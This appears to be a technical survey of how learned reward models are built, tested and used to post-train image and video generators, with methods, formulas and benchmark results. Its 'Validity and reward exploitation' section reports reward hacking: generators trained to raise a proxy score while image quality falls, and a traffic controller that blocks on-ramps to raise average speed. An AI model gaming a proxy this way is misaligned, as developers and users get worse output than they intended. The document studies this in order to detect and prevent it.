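# Reward-model validity in post-training of image and video generators

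## How a learned reward is used to train an image or video generator

A text-to-image or text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture or a clip. It first learns from a huge collection of captioned images or videos, but the result falls short of what users want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual faults: wrong numbers of objects, duplicated or missing limbs, unattractive styles, and harmful content. Developers therefore adjust the generator in a later stage, called post-training, so that its outputs score higher. The score usually comes from a reward model, a trained model that takes an image or video and its prompt and returns a number.

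The developer wants to improve an *intended property* of the generator's outputs, such as faithfulness to the prompt or freedom from distortions. Nobody can compute that property directly, so training raises a *proxy reward*, a number used in its place. The *base model* is the generator before this training.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, which learn to undo noise. In the flow version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe, training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise x₁:

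xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes many small steps in the opposite direction until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in many of the experiments, takes 40 steps by default. Recent video generators use the same framework.

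This process makes rewards awkward to apply. A reward model judges finished images, so its scores become useful only late in the process. When Xu and colleagues scored the images emerging during a 40-step run, every score was low up to step 15, and good and bad results were generally distinguishable only from about step 30. Standard reinforcement learning also needs the exact probability of a model's output, which language models can compute easily but diffusion models cannot. The training methods below differ largely in how they deal with this missing probability.

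### From human choices to a score

The usual raw material for a reward model is a comparison. A person sees two images made from the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives image A a score of 1.8 and image B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted share of people who would choose A is about 73%. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

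Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen image preferred). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a choice that contradicts the scores changes them more. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt and split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine images gave up to 36 pairs. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used an equivalent loss that also allows ties, with a target probability of one half. In *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single score, to allow for annotators who disagree or make mistakes.

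Early reward models adapted CLIP or BLIP, networks that encode images and text so that a program can compare them. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), for example, adapted CLIP. Newer reward models start from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest training set in the table, which draws on Arena, a public site where users vote between images from competing generators.

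| Reward model | Year | Who chose | Comparisons | Starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) | 2023 | Trained annotators, after rating each image for alignment, fidelity and harmlessness | 136,892 | BLIP |
| PickScore (Kirstain and colleagues) | 2023 | Users of a web app, judging images made from their own prompts | 583,747 | CLIP-H |
| HPSv2 (Wu and colleagues) | 2023 | 50 contracted labellers without art training | 798,090 | CLIP |
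| HPSv3 (Ma and colleagues) | 2025 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus selections by Midjourney users | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL |
| Arena reward model (Ban and colleagues) | 2026 | Arena voters | about 5 million | Qwen3.6-27B |

### Kinds of reward

All five models in the table are *preference rewards*, which are meant to measure how much people like an image overall. The HPSv3 annotators chose by aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and coherence, with no fixed standard for weighing these against each other. The Pick-a-Pic users had a picture in mind that the prompt only partly described. A preference score therefore combines several properties in proportions that nobody set. Ban and colleagues found that such scores respond to general attractiveness and largely miss properties that seldom decide which image people prefer, such as whether every requested object is present.

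An aesthetic predictor scores only an image's visual appeal, regardless of the prompt. The dataset group LAION trained the commonly used one on absolute ratings that people gave to photographs and generated images, according to Wu and colleagues.

For some properties a program can do the scoring. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, ran an object detector on each image and used its average confidence in the requested objects as the reward. Liu and colleagues turned detector output into a rule for counting:

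r = 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

If the detector finds three cups when the prompt asked for four, the image scores 0.75. For lettering, a text reader transcribes the image, and the score is 1 minus the number of edits needed to correct the transcription divided by the length of the requested string. A sign that reads "COFEE" instead of "COFFEE" needs one edit in six characters, so it scores 0.83. These are *verifiable rewards*, scores that a fixed program computes without a learned judge. The name slightly overstates how verifiable they are, because only the scoring rule is fixed, while the detector and the text reader are trained networks that make errors.

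A vision-language judge is a general model that takes images and text and grades or compares outputs as instructed. It can assess any property a developer can put into words. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), the judge reasons before scoring, and its score was the only reward used to train three generators.

A *rubric reward* breaks the judge's task into small questions. Before training began, Ban and colleagues had a language model turn each of 10,000 training prompts into a checklist of about 18 yes/no questions. During training, a vision-language model answers the questions for each new image, and the reward is the share of favourable answers. *Lens* (2026) uses a simpler form in which GPT-4.1-mini receives the prompt, the image and one criterion, and returns 1 or 0 with no explanation. A rubric reward is easier to inspect than a preference score because a low value comes with a list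 of failed items, but it covers only what is on the checklist.

Nearly all rewards score one output at a time, so they can't measure diversity, which is a property of a set of images. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward that scores a whole batch by how evenly the people in it are distributed across skin tones.

### Ways of using a reward

The simplest use of a learned reward involves no training. In *best-of-n selection*, the generator makes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and added stock phrases to the prompt, then used PickScore to choose an image. Human raters preferred the chosen image to the unmodified model's output 71.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 first to find which of several generators scored best on a given prompt, then to pick among that generator's images. Best-of-n selection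 requires n generations for every image delivered, so Xu and colleagues looked for a way to build the improvement into the generator itself.

Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, relies on *backpropagation through the reward*. Because the reward model is a neural network, it is possible to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score, and from that how changing each of the generator's weights would affect it. ReFL runs the denoising process to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image from there, scores that prediction and sends the gradient back through that one step. Always using the final step made training unstable. Xu and colleagues also mixed in the ordinary training loss on captioned images to slow overfitting. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) groups ReFL with two similar methods, DRaFT and AlignProp. Zhang and colleagues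 pointed out that the approach works only with differentiable rewards, which rules out a program that counts letters, and that it needs a lot of memory when the gradient passes through the full sampling process.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images. Its starting point is a mathematical identity. If a generator π* is the best possible one for a reward r, subject to a penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model π_ref, then

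r(x, c) = β·log [π*(x | c) / π_ref(x | c)] + a term that depends only on the prompt c

When the reward is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, its prompt term cancels because both images share the prompt. This leaves a loss that fits the generator directly to people's choices. Diffusion models cannot supply the probabilities in this loss, so Diffusion-DPO, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes, replaces them with denoising errors derived from a bound on the loss. The generator then learns to improve on the reference model's denoising more for preferred images than for rejected ones.

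*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives three reasons to avoid reinforcement learning: it is unstable, it takes a lot of compute, and it can exploit flaws in a reward model. DPO reduces the compute needed but still relies on a proxy, because the recorded choices stand in for the intended property.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes DPO as an offline method that learns from a fixed set of pairs, and contrasts it with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which scores new outputs during training. GRPO was developed for language models, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to flow models in 2025. They treated each denoising step as a decision and gave the reward after the last one. A flow model normally samples deterministically, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image. Their method, Flow-GRPO, adds a little random noise at each step, with a correction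 that keeps the overall distribution of images unchanged. The outcome of each step then follows a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute.

For each prompt c the generator makes a group of G images. The advantage of image i is its reward relative to the group:

Âᵢ = [R(xᵢ, c) − mean of the group's rewards] / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and the steps that produced the first two less likely. Rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give the same advantages. GRPO therefore depends on the ranking and relative spacing of rewards within a group, and a trivial difference in score affects training as much as a large one.

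The full objective, which training maximises, averages the following over prompts, images and steps:

min(ρ·Âᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Âᵢ) − β·D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ is the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under the generator that produced the image. The clip removes the incentive to move ρ outside a narrow range around 1, which keeps each update small. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current generator π_θ has moved from the reference model π_ref, usually the base model. For flow models, it reduces to a weighted squared difference between the two models' predicted velocities. The weight β sets the strength of this *KL penalty*, which restrains exploitation but slows training.

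With verifiable rewards, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, which tests object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%, and its text-rendering score from 59% to 92%. Flow-GRPO generated its training images in 10 denoising steps, compared with 40 in normal use. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025, with extensions to video, image editing, speech and 3D models.

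*DiffusionNFT* drops step probabilities altogether. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, also generate a group of images per prompt and compare each raw reward with the group's average, but they convert the result to a weight r between 0 and 1. They then add fresh noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training, and minimise

r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is the correct velocity for the noised image, v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ. The old generator made the images, the current one is in training, and β here sets the size of the update and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. For an image with r = 1 the loss pulls the generator's prediction towards that image. With r = 0 it pushes the prediction the opposite way by the same amount, and at r = 0.5 the two forces cancel. Training on the good images alone led to collapse.

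The method needs only finished images and their scores, so it works with any sampler and does not require storing the intermediate steps. Zheng and colleagues found it 3 to 25 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO across four tasks. On GenEval, it raised the score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score was low because they chose to train without classifier-free guidance, a sampling aid that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Greater efficiency does not necessarily make training safer, because the method raises the reward score even when that score is flawed.

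### What developers use now

In 2023 and 2024, most work used a single preference or aesthetic score with reward backpropagation, early reinforcement learning methods or DPO. Recipes from 2026 combine several rewards and train online with Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) follows Flow-GRPO with an aesthetic reward and a text-image alignment reward. Ban and colleagues use DiffusionNFT with a preference reward and rubric rewards.

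*WeLM-Image* (November 2026) documents a current recipe in unusual detail. It trains with DiffusionNFT on four vision-language rewards: a rubric for alignment with the prompt, an aesthetic score that includes a detector for deformed structures, a check on rendered text, and a naturalness score that checks for plastic textures and implausibly even lighting. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt without seeing any image, and the same rubric applies to every candidate for that prompt. The judge sees all the candidates together, which makes small differences easier to detect. The developers normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them up. They vary the weights by subject, giving more to rendered text for typography prompts and more to aesthetics and deformation for portraits. They also discard prompts on which the base model nearly always succeeds or nearly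 always fails, because a group with equal rewards provides no training signal.

For image editing, *WeLM-Image* combines three checklist scores, each between 0 and 1, by multiplication as well as addition:

r = r_P·(0.4 + 0.4·r_C + 0.2·r_Q)

where P stands for following the instruction, C for consistency with the original and Q for visual quality. A generator that returned the original photograph untouched would have perfect consistency. Under a plain weighted sum it would earn a good part of the reward for doing nothing; here it earns zero.

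### Validity and reward exploitation

That formula prevents one way of raising the score without improving the property it is meant to measure. The *validity* of a reward is the degree to which a higher score means more of the intended property. It depends on the property and the images being scored as well as on the reward model. A score may be valid for prompt faithfulness but useless for anatomy, or reliable on photographs but unreliable on line drawings. The *domain of validity* is the set of prompts, styles, subjects and generators for which a developer can trust the reward's rankings. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) attribute the limits of this domain to learned rewards being accurate only within the distribution of their training data, and to rule-based rewards checking specific attributes and missing the rest of the image.

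*Reward exploitation* occurs when training raises the proxy reward but the intended property does not improve or gets worse. Most papers call it reward hacking. An early example comes from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five training methods on the same base model. ReFL had the highest ImageReward score, 1.29 compared with 0.85 for their own reinforcement learning method, but human raters ranked ReFL fourth and the reinforcement learning method first. The ReFL images had become over-detailed, with fine-grained noise.

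Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the idea into a formal definition, which He and colleagues adapted to image generators. Let R be the true reward, the number that a perfect measure of the intended property would give, and let R̃ be the proxy. Write J(π, R) for the average reward that generator π earns under R. The proxy is *hackable* with respect to a reference model π_ref if

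J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃)

In words, some generator that does as well as possible on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference model. The reference model is a natural threshold because a developer whose trained generator falls below it would have done better to skip the training. Zhang's comparison ranks the trained generators against one another, so it does not settle whether ReFL fell below the reference model.

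Laidlaw and colleagues add a condition to the definition that the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the reference model's own behaviour. This excludes absurd cases such as the negative of the true reward, which would be disastrous to maximise but was never a plausible proxy. In their example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but a controller trained on average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway ran freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. An image reward that ranks the base model's outputs correctly can fail in the same way once training produces images that the base model would almost never have made.

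The definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes a run that doubles the score but leaves image quality unchanged, even though the developer gains nothing from such a run. It is broader because it concerns generators that maximise the proxy completely, whereas real training stops well short of that. Under an earlier definition, from Skalse and colleagues in 2022, a proxy is unhackable only if no amount of optimising it can lower the true reward. They found that only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualifies. Every practical image reward is therefore likely to be hackable in principle, but a developer can still benefit from one by stopping before the proxy and the property diverge.

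## Testing whether a reward model measures the intended property

Comparing a reward model's rankings with people's judgements can reveal many of its faults before a developer uses it to train a generator. The usual measure is *preference accuracy*, the share of human-judged pairs that the reward model ranks as people did, which is 50% for random guessing.

### Preference accuracy and its ceiling

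ImageReward's test set holds 6,399 comparisons on 466 prompts. Xu and colleagues reported 65.1% accuracy for their model, 57.4% for the LAION aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for CLIP. The model's accuracy is not far below the rate at which people agree with each other. Two of the trained annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time.

Disagreement among people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their preferences, but that limit can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose a share p of people prefer image A to image B. Two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A perfect reward model, which always ranks the majority's choice higher, matches a random person with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is never lower. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement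 rate of 65.3% would mean a split of about 78 to 22, and a perfect reward model would score about 78%. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would score only 65.3%.

ImageReward could therefore be at its ceiling or 13 points below it, and one vote per pair is not enough to tell which. The ceiling on this test set is probably a little higher than these figures suggest, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. Several votes per pair would show which pairs people disagree on. They also reduce noise, because the annotators' majority choice matched a researcher's 73.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a single annotator's choice.

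People agree far more on the narrower question of whether an image matches its prompt. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators to rate each of 300 images as a match, a partial match or not a match. When two images had the same prompt, each annotator ranked them as the other four did 94% of the time, though this figure excludes pairs with similar average ratings, which are harder to agree on. On the same pairs, the best of six candidate rewards agreed with the annotators 76% of the time, and disagreement among the annotators explains little of that gap.

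### Judging looks instead of the prompt

In an ordinary preference pair, two images made from one prompt differ in style, sharpness, distortions and faithfulness to the prompt at once. If the more attractive image usually wins, a reward model can fit the recorded choices without using the prompt. Xu's results hint at this, since the aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, yet it predicted people's choices better than CLIP, which measures how well image and text match.

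Aesthetic quality can also help predict ratings of faithfulness to the prompt alone. GenAI-Bench is a public collection of such ratings for images from six generators. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that the aesthetic predictor ranked 63.0% of its same-prompt pairs correctly, compared with 61.6% for a CLIP-based score. On images from BAGEL alone, the 14-billion-parameter generator they were training, the aesthetic predictor's accuracy fell to between 51% and 52%. A likely reason is that stronger generators make images that are both prettier and more faithful, so looks are a clue to faithfulness when a test mixes generators. That clue largely disappears when all the images come from one generator, as they do during training.

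### Holding the image fixed

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, removed looks from the test altogether. They paired one image x with two prompts, a correct one c₊ and an incorrect one c₋, and counted how often

r(x, c₊) > r(x, c₋)

Whatever the reward model adds for an attractive image, it adds to both scores. An aesthetic predictor would tie on every pair.

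Su and colleagues built the pairs from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground has captions that arrange the same things differently. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps an object or attribute. WhatsUp and part of CV-Bench cover positions, while CountBench and another part of CV-Bench cover counting. For comparison, they used an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a reward model without training it on preferences. They asked it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

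| Reward (accuracy, %) | ImageRewardDB preferences | Visual understanding, average | Winoground | CV-Bench relations | WhatsUp positions | CV-Bench counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
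| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The three older reward models score close to chance on arrangement, position and one of the counting tests. HPSv3 does better, but compared with the model that Su and colleagues give as its base, it scored 10.2 points higher on ImageRewardDB, the preference test, and 12.9 points lower on visual understanding. It fell by 16.6 points on Winoground, 10.2 and 11.0 on the two spatial tests, and 7.8 on CV-Bench counting. Among the visual-understanding tests, only CountBench improved, by 1.2 points. On SugarCrepe's added objects, HPSv3 scored 79.9%, while the much smaller ImageReward scored 96.1%.

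The size of the loss is somewhat uncertain because Su and colleagues compare HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas Ma and colleagues reported starting from the older Qwen2-VL. Part of the gap may be a difference between those two base models. However, controlled training runs show that preference training itself reduces visual understanding. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B on ImageRewardDB alone, its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its visual understanding fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Visual understanding also fell in another small model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, from 76.1% to 69.4%.

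A generator can learn the wrong behavior from a reward model that doesn't measure the intended property. After training with HPSv3, one generator produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background.

### Why gentler training did not solve it

The base model already has the needed skill, so an obvious remedy is to change it less. Su and colleagues tried three ways to do this, all with Qwen3-2B and ImageRewardDB. Their standard recipe updates the last nine layers of the language model and adds a small output layer that produces the score.

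The lightest fine-tuning runs either updated only the last four layers or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. These models kept slightly more visual understanding, though still far less than the base model, and lost some preference accuracy. Overfitting cannot fully explain the loss of visual understanding, because the earliest checkpoints did worse on it than later ones.

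*Weight merging* averages the trained model with the original:

merged weights = (1 − λ)·base weights + λ·trained weights

Preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, with no merging. At intermediate values, visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two endpoints, and it was especially poor when λ was small. The theory behind merging concerns performance on the fine-tuning task, so it doesn't guarantee anything about skills that task did not use.

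The last attempt dropped the new output layer and trained the probability of "Yes" directly on preferences. This preserved most of the visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points. The loss function probably contributes to this drop. It puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, and that difference cannot exceed 1, so the model can never predict a preference stronger than sigmoid(1), or 73%, even for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

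### Training on pairs that share an image

Su and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in the data, and turned their test format into training data. Their argument starts by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, and m(x, c) is what remains, which depends on the match between image and prompt. For an ordinary pair with images x₁ and x₂, the Bradley-Terry loss depends on

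[a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)]

so training can reduce the loss by adjusting a alone. For a pair that shares an image, a(x) cancels and leaves m(x, c₊) − m(x, c₋). The only way to reduce the loss is to tell the correct prompt from the wrong one.

Each *CrossPair* matches one image with a correct prompt and a wrong one. Researchers made about 37,000 of these pairs from existing datasets, without new images or annotators. They created the wrong prompts by swapping attributes between objects, reversing a spatial relation such as left and right, or changing a count by one. For example, one pair uses the prompts "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". They mixed the CrossPairs with about 120,000 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB, so CrossPairs made up roughly a quarter of the data.

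| Qwen3-2B (accuracy, %) | ImageRewardDB preferences | Visual understanding, average | Winoground | CV-Bench relations | WhatsUp positions | CV-Bench counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 87.3 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary and shared-image pairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 74.5 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

The added pairs restored the average without lowering preference accuracy, but the Winoground score recovered only partly, and accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial relations fell further. The format of the data matters as well as its content. When Su and colleagues trained on the same material as ordinary questions and answers alongside the preference loss, visual understanding reached 82.2% and preference accuracy 65.2%.

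On GenEval's prompts, best-of-50 selection with the new reward scored 64.5% on the fast generator SD-Turbo, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3, the next best reward. On FLUX.1-schnell, another fast generator, it scored 78.1% against 75.7%. The lead was within sampling noise with few candidates per prompt, and became clear from 16 candidates on SD-Turbo and 30 on FLUX.1-schnell.

The reinforcement learning experiment used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations on Pick-a-Pic prompts, which do not resemble GenEval's. The model reached 61.5% on GenEval, higher than with any other reward tested. The reported average advantage was 4.0% in best-of-n selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. An aesthetic predictor gave nearly the same scores to the generators trained with and without shared-image pairs, so the gain in faithfulness did not obviously make the images look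 worse.

### Pairs of images that differ in one respect

A shared-image test checks how a reward model ranks prompts for the same image, but training a generator requires the reward model to rank images. A developer therefore also needs pairs of images that differ only in the intended property.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) built *MJ-BENCH* from human-checked pairs in which one image is better for a reason that a person can verify. For prompt alignment, they selected pairs from public datasets that differ in objects, attributes, actions, positions or counts. For image quality, they masked a hand, face, limb or torso and had a model repaint it in distorted form, or they blurred the image. For safety, they generated one image from a harmful prompt and another from the same prompt without its most toxic words, or they painted over explicit areas of an image.

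A reward model can be accurate on one property and inaccurate on another. HPSv2.1 preferred the undistorted image in 93.5% of the pairs on which it gave a clear preference, but the safer image in only 41.3%. Su and colleagues used the alignment pairs to test whether adding shared-image pairs to the training data also improved accuracy on pairs in a different format. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0%. It rose by 6.9 points on actions, although none of the altered prompts in the added pairs had changed an action.

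Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, built a stricter test of position. GPT-5 wrote a detailed prompt and then a copy with one to three spatial relations changed, such as a kettle and a frying pan swapping burners. The same generator made an image from each prompt, so neither image had a general advantage in style. After human checks, 365 pairs remained. The reward model passed on a pair if it scored the image that matched the original prompt higher.

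ImageReward scored 47.9%, PickScore 50.9% and HPSv2.1 46.3%, all close to guessing. HPSv3 reached 65.2%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B without fine-tuning 76.4%, GPT-5 89.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%. Every model did worse on pairs with a single changed relation. SpatialScore, which Tang and colleagues trained on 80,000 pairs of the same kind, scored 95.8%. Its training and test pairs came from the same procedure and three generators, so this score is weak evidence of its accuracy on other images.

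A vision-language judge that sees both images at once also needs to be tested for sensitivity to their order. Chen, Du and colleagues found that InternVL-Chat was right on 75.8% of alignment pairs when the better image came first and on 34.8% when it came second. Tang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

### Within-prompt accuracy and pooled AUROC

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues compared six rewards on two measures. *Within-prompt accuracy* is the share of image pairs from the same prompt in which the better image has the higher reward. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen good image has a higher reward than a randomly chosen bad one, with images pooled from all prompts. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

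Suppose a generator makes ten images for each of two prompts, and nine are good for "a cat" but only one is good for "seven forks". A reward that gives 0.9 to every cat image and 0.2 to every fork image reflects only which prompt is easier. Of the 100 pairs of a good and a bad image, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one incorrectly. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90, while its within-prompt accuracy is 0.50.

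Now suppose the good cat images score 0.3, the bad cat image 0.2, the good fork image 0.9 and the bad fork images 0.8. The ranking within each prompt is perfect, but the AUROC is only 0.19.

GRPO subtracts each group's average score, so any amount added to the scores of all the images for one prompt cancels out. Under the first reward, every image's score equals its group's average, so the generator learns nothing. The second reward is ideal for GRPO. A developer who plans to use GRPO should therefore choose a reward by its within-prompt accuracy. The same holds for DiffusionNFT.

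Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues checked the rewards against three sets of judgements: the GenEval object detector's results on 357,500 BAGEL images, the GenAI-Bench ratings, and ratings from their own five annotators. The best reward, QwenVQAScore, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training. It asks the model whether the image matches the prompt and scores the image by how much more probable "Yes" is than "No".

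| Reward | Detector: within-prompt | Detector: AUROC | GenAI-Bench: within-prompt | GenAI-Bench: AUROC | Own annotators: within-prompt | Own annotators: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVQAScore | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.854 | 0.756 | 0.816 |
| ImageReward | 0.630 | 0.593 | 0.707 | 0.773 | 0.608 | 0.620 |
| PickScore | 0.577 | 0.611 | 0.718 | 0.770 | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| CLIPScore | 0.589 | 0.537 | 0.616 | 0.630 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
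| Aesthetic predictor | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.630 | 0.626 | 0.517 | 0.514 |

The choice of measure can change which reward looks better. On the detector's labels, ImageReward beats PickScore within prompts, but PickScore has the higher AUROC. On GenAI-Bench the reverse is true, though by small margins.

AUROC still matters when a developer applies one cut-off to every prompt, for example to filter training data. QwenVQAScore has the best AUROC in the table, yet a cut-off of 0.5 missed more than half of the images that the detector marked as wrong. Differences between prompts also affected Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' own training. They used reward-weighted regression, which trains on the generator's own images and gives more weight to those with high scores. They normalised the rewards over the whole dataset, and an image one standard deviation above the overall mean counted about 148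 times as much as an average image, so an easy prompt could dominate the training.

Even within-prompt accuracy somewhat overstates a reward model's quality, because it excludes pairs that annotators rated about equally, and GRPO does not exclude them. Tang and colleagues noticed that on easy prompts, where most images score well, some good images score below the group average, so training pushes the generator away from them. They trained on only the six highest-scoring and six lowest-scoring images in each group of 24, which sped up training.

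### Does test accuracy predict the trained generator?

Some evidence suggests that image generators improve more when trained with a reward model that is better at ranking images made from the same prompt. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues trained BAGEL with QwenVQAScore and, separately, with ImageReward, which is less accurate at this ranking. BAGEL scored 0.83 on GenEval with QwenVQAScore and 0.80 with ImageReward. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge, QwenVQAScore raised BAGEL's score from 0.70 to 0.72, while ImageReward lowered it to 0.68. On a test of rendered text, BAGEL scored 0.189 with QwenVQAScore and 0.040 with ImageReward. The comparison covers only two rewards, though QwenVQAScore led to higher scores on all four benchmarks.

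Tang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, with SpatialScore as the reward and saw broad gains. The generator's score for spatial relations on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long prompts, rose from 0.871 to 0.932, and its GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.78. They did not train with any of the less accurate learned rewards, so the experiment shows that an accurate reward can work, but not that a less accurate one would have failed.

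Reward models with the same preference accuracy can have opposite effects in training, as Su and colleagues show most clearly. They trained one reward model with shared-image pairs and one without, and both scored 66.3% on ImageRewardDB. Reinforcement learning with the first model raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score steadily to 61.5%. With the model trained without shared-image pairs, the score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. The shared-image test and the MJ-Bench alignment pairs, which isolate the intended property, each separated the two reward models by more than 5 points and so were better guides than preference accuracy.

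In the widest comparison, Chen, Du and colleagues used DPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preferences of six judges, then had people rank the resulting generators. They concluded that the human rankings largely followed the benchmark. This holds for safety, where the judges' accuracies, excluding ties, ranged from 41% to 100%, and ordering the judges by accuracy gives a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking.

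For alignment, a judge's accuracy is only weakly related to how people ranked the generator trained with it. People ranked the generator trained with HPSv2.1 best, yet HPSv2.1 had the lowest accuracy of the six judges (47.3%) when ties counted as errors and the highest (70.1%) when ties were left out. Across all six judges, the rank correlation between accuracy and the human ranking is −0.14 with ties counted as errors and 0.31 without ties. The alignment accuracies without ties covered a much narrower range, from 56% to 70%. Six judges are too few for a firm estimate, but the pattern suggests that large differences in judge accuracy affect how good the trained generator is, while small ones may not.

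Best-of-n selection is a more direct check, because it shows which images the reward scores highest among those the generator already makes. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, tested this on Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Choosing the best of four images gave GenEval scores of 84.5% with UnifiedReward, 82.4% with ImageReward and 82.1% with HPS. The three rewards ranked in the same order when used for training, with both GRPO and DPO.

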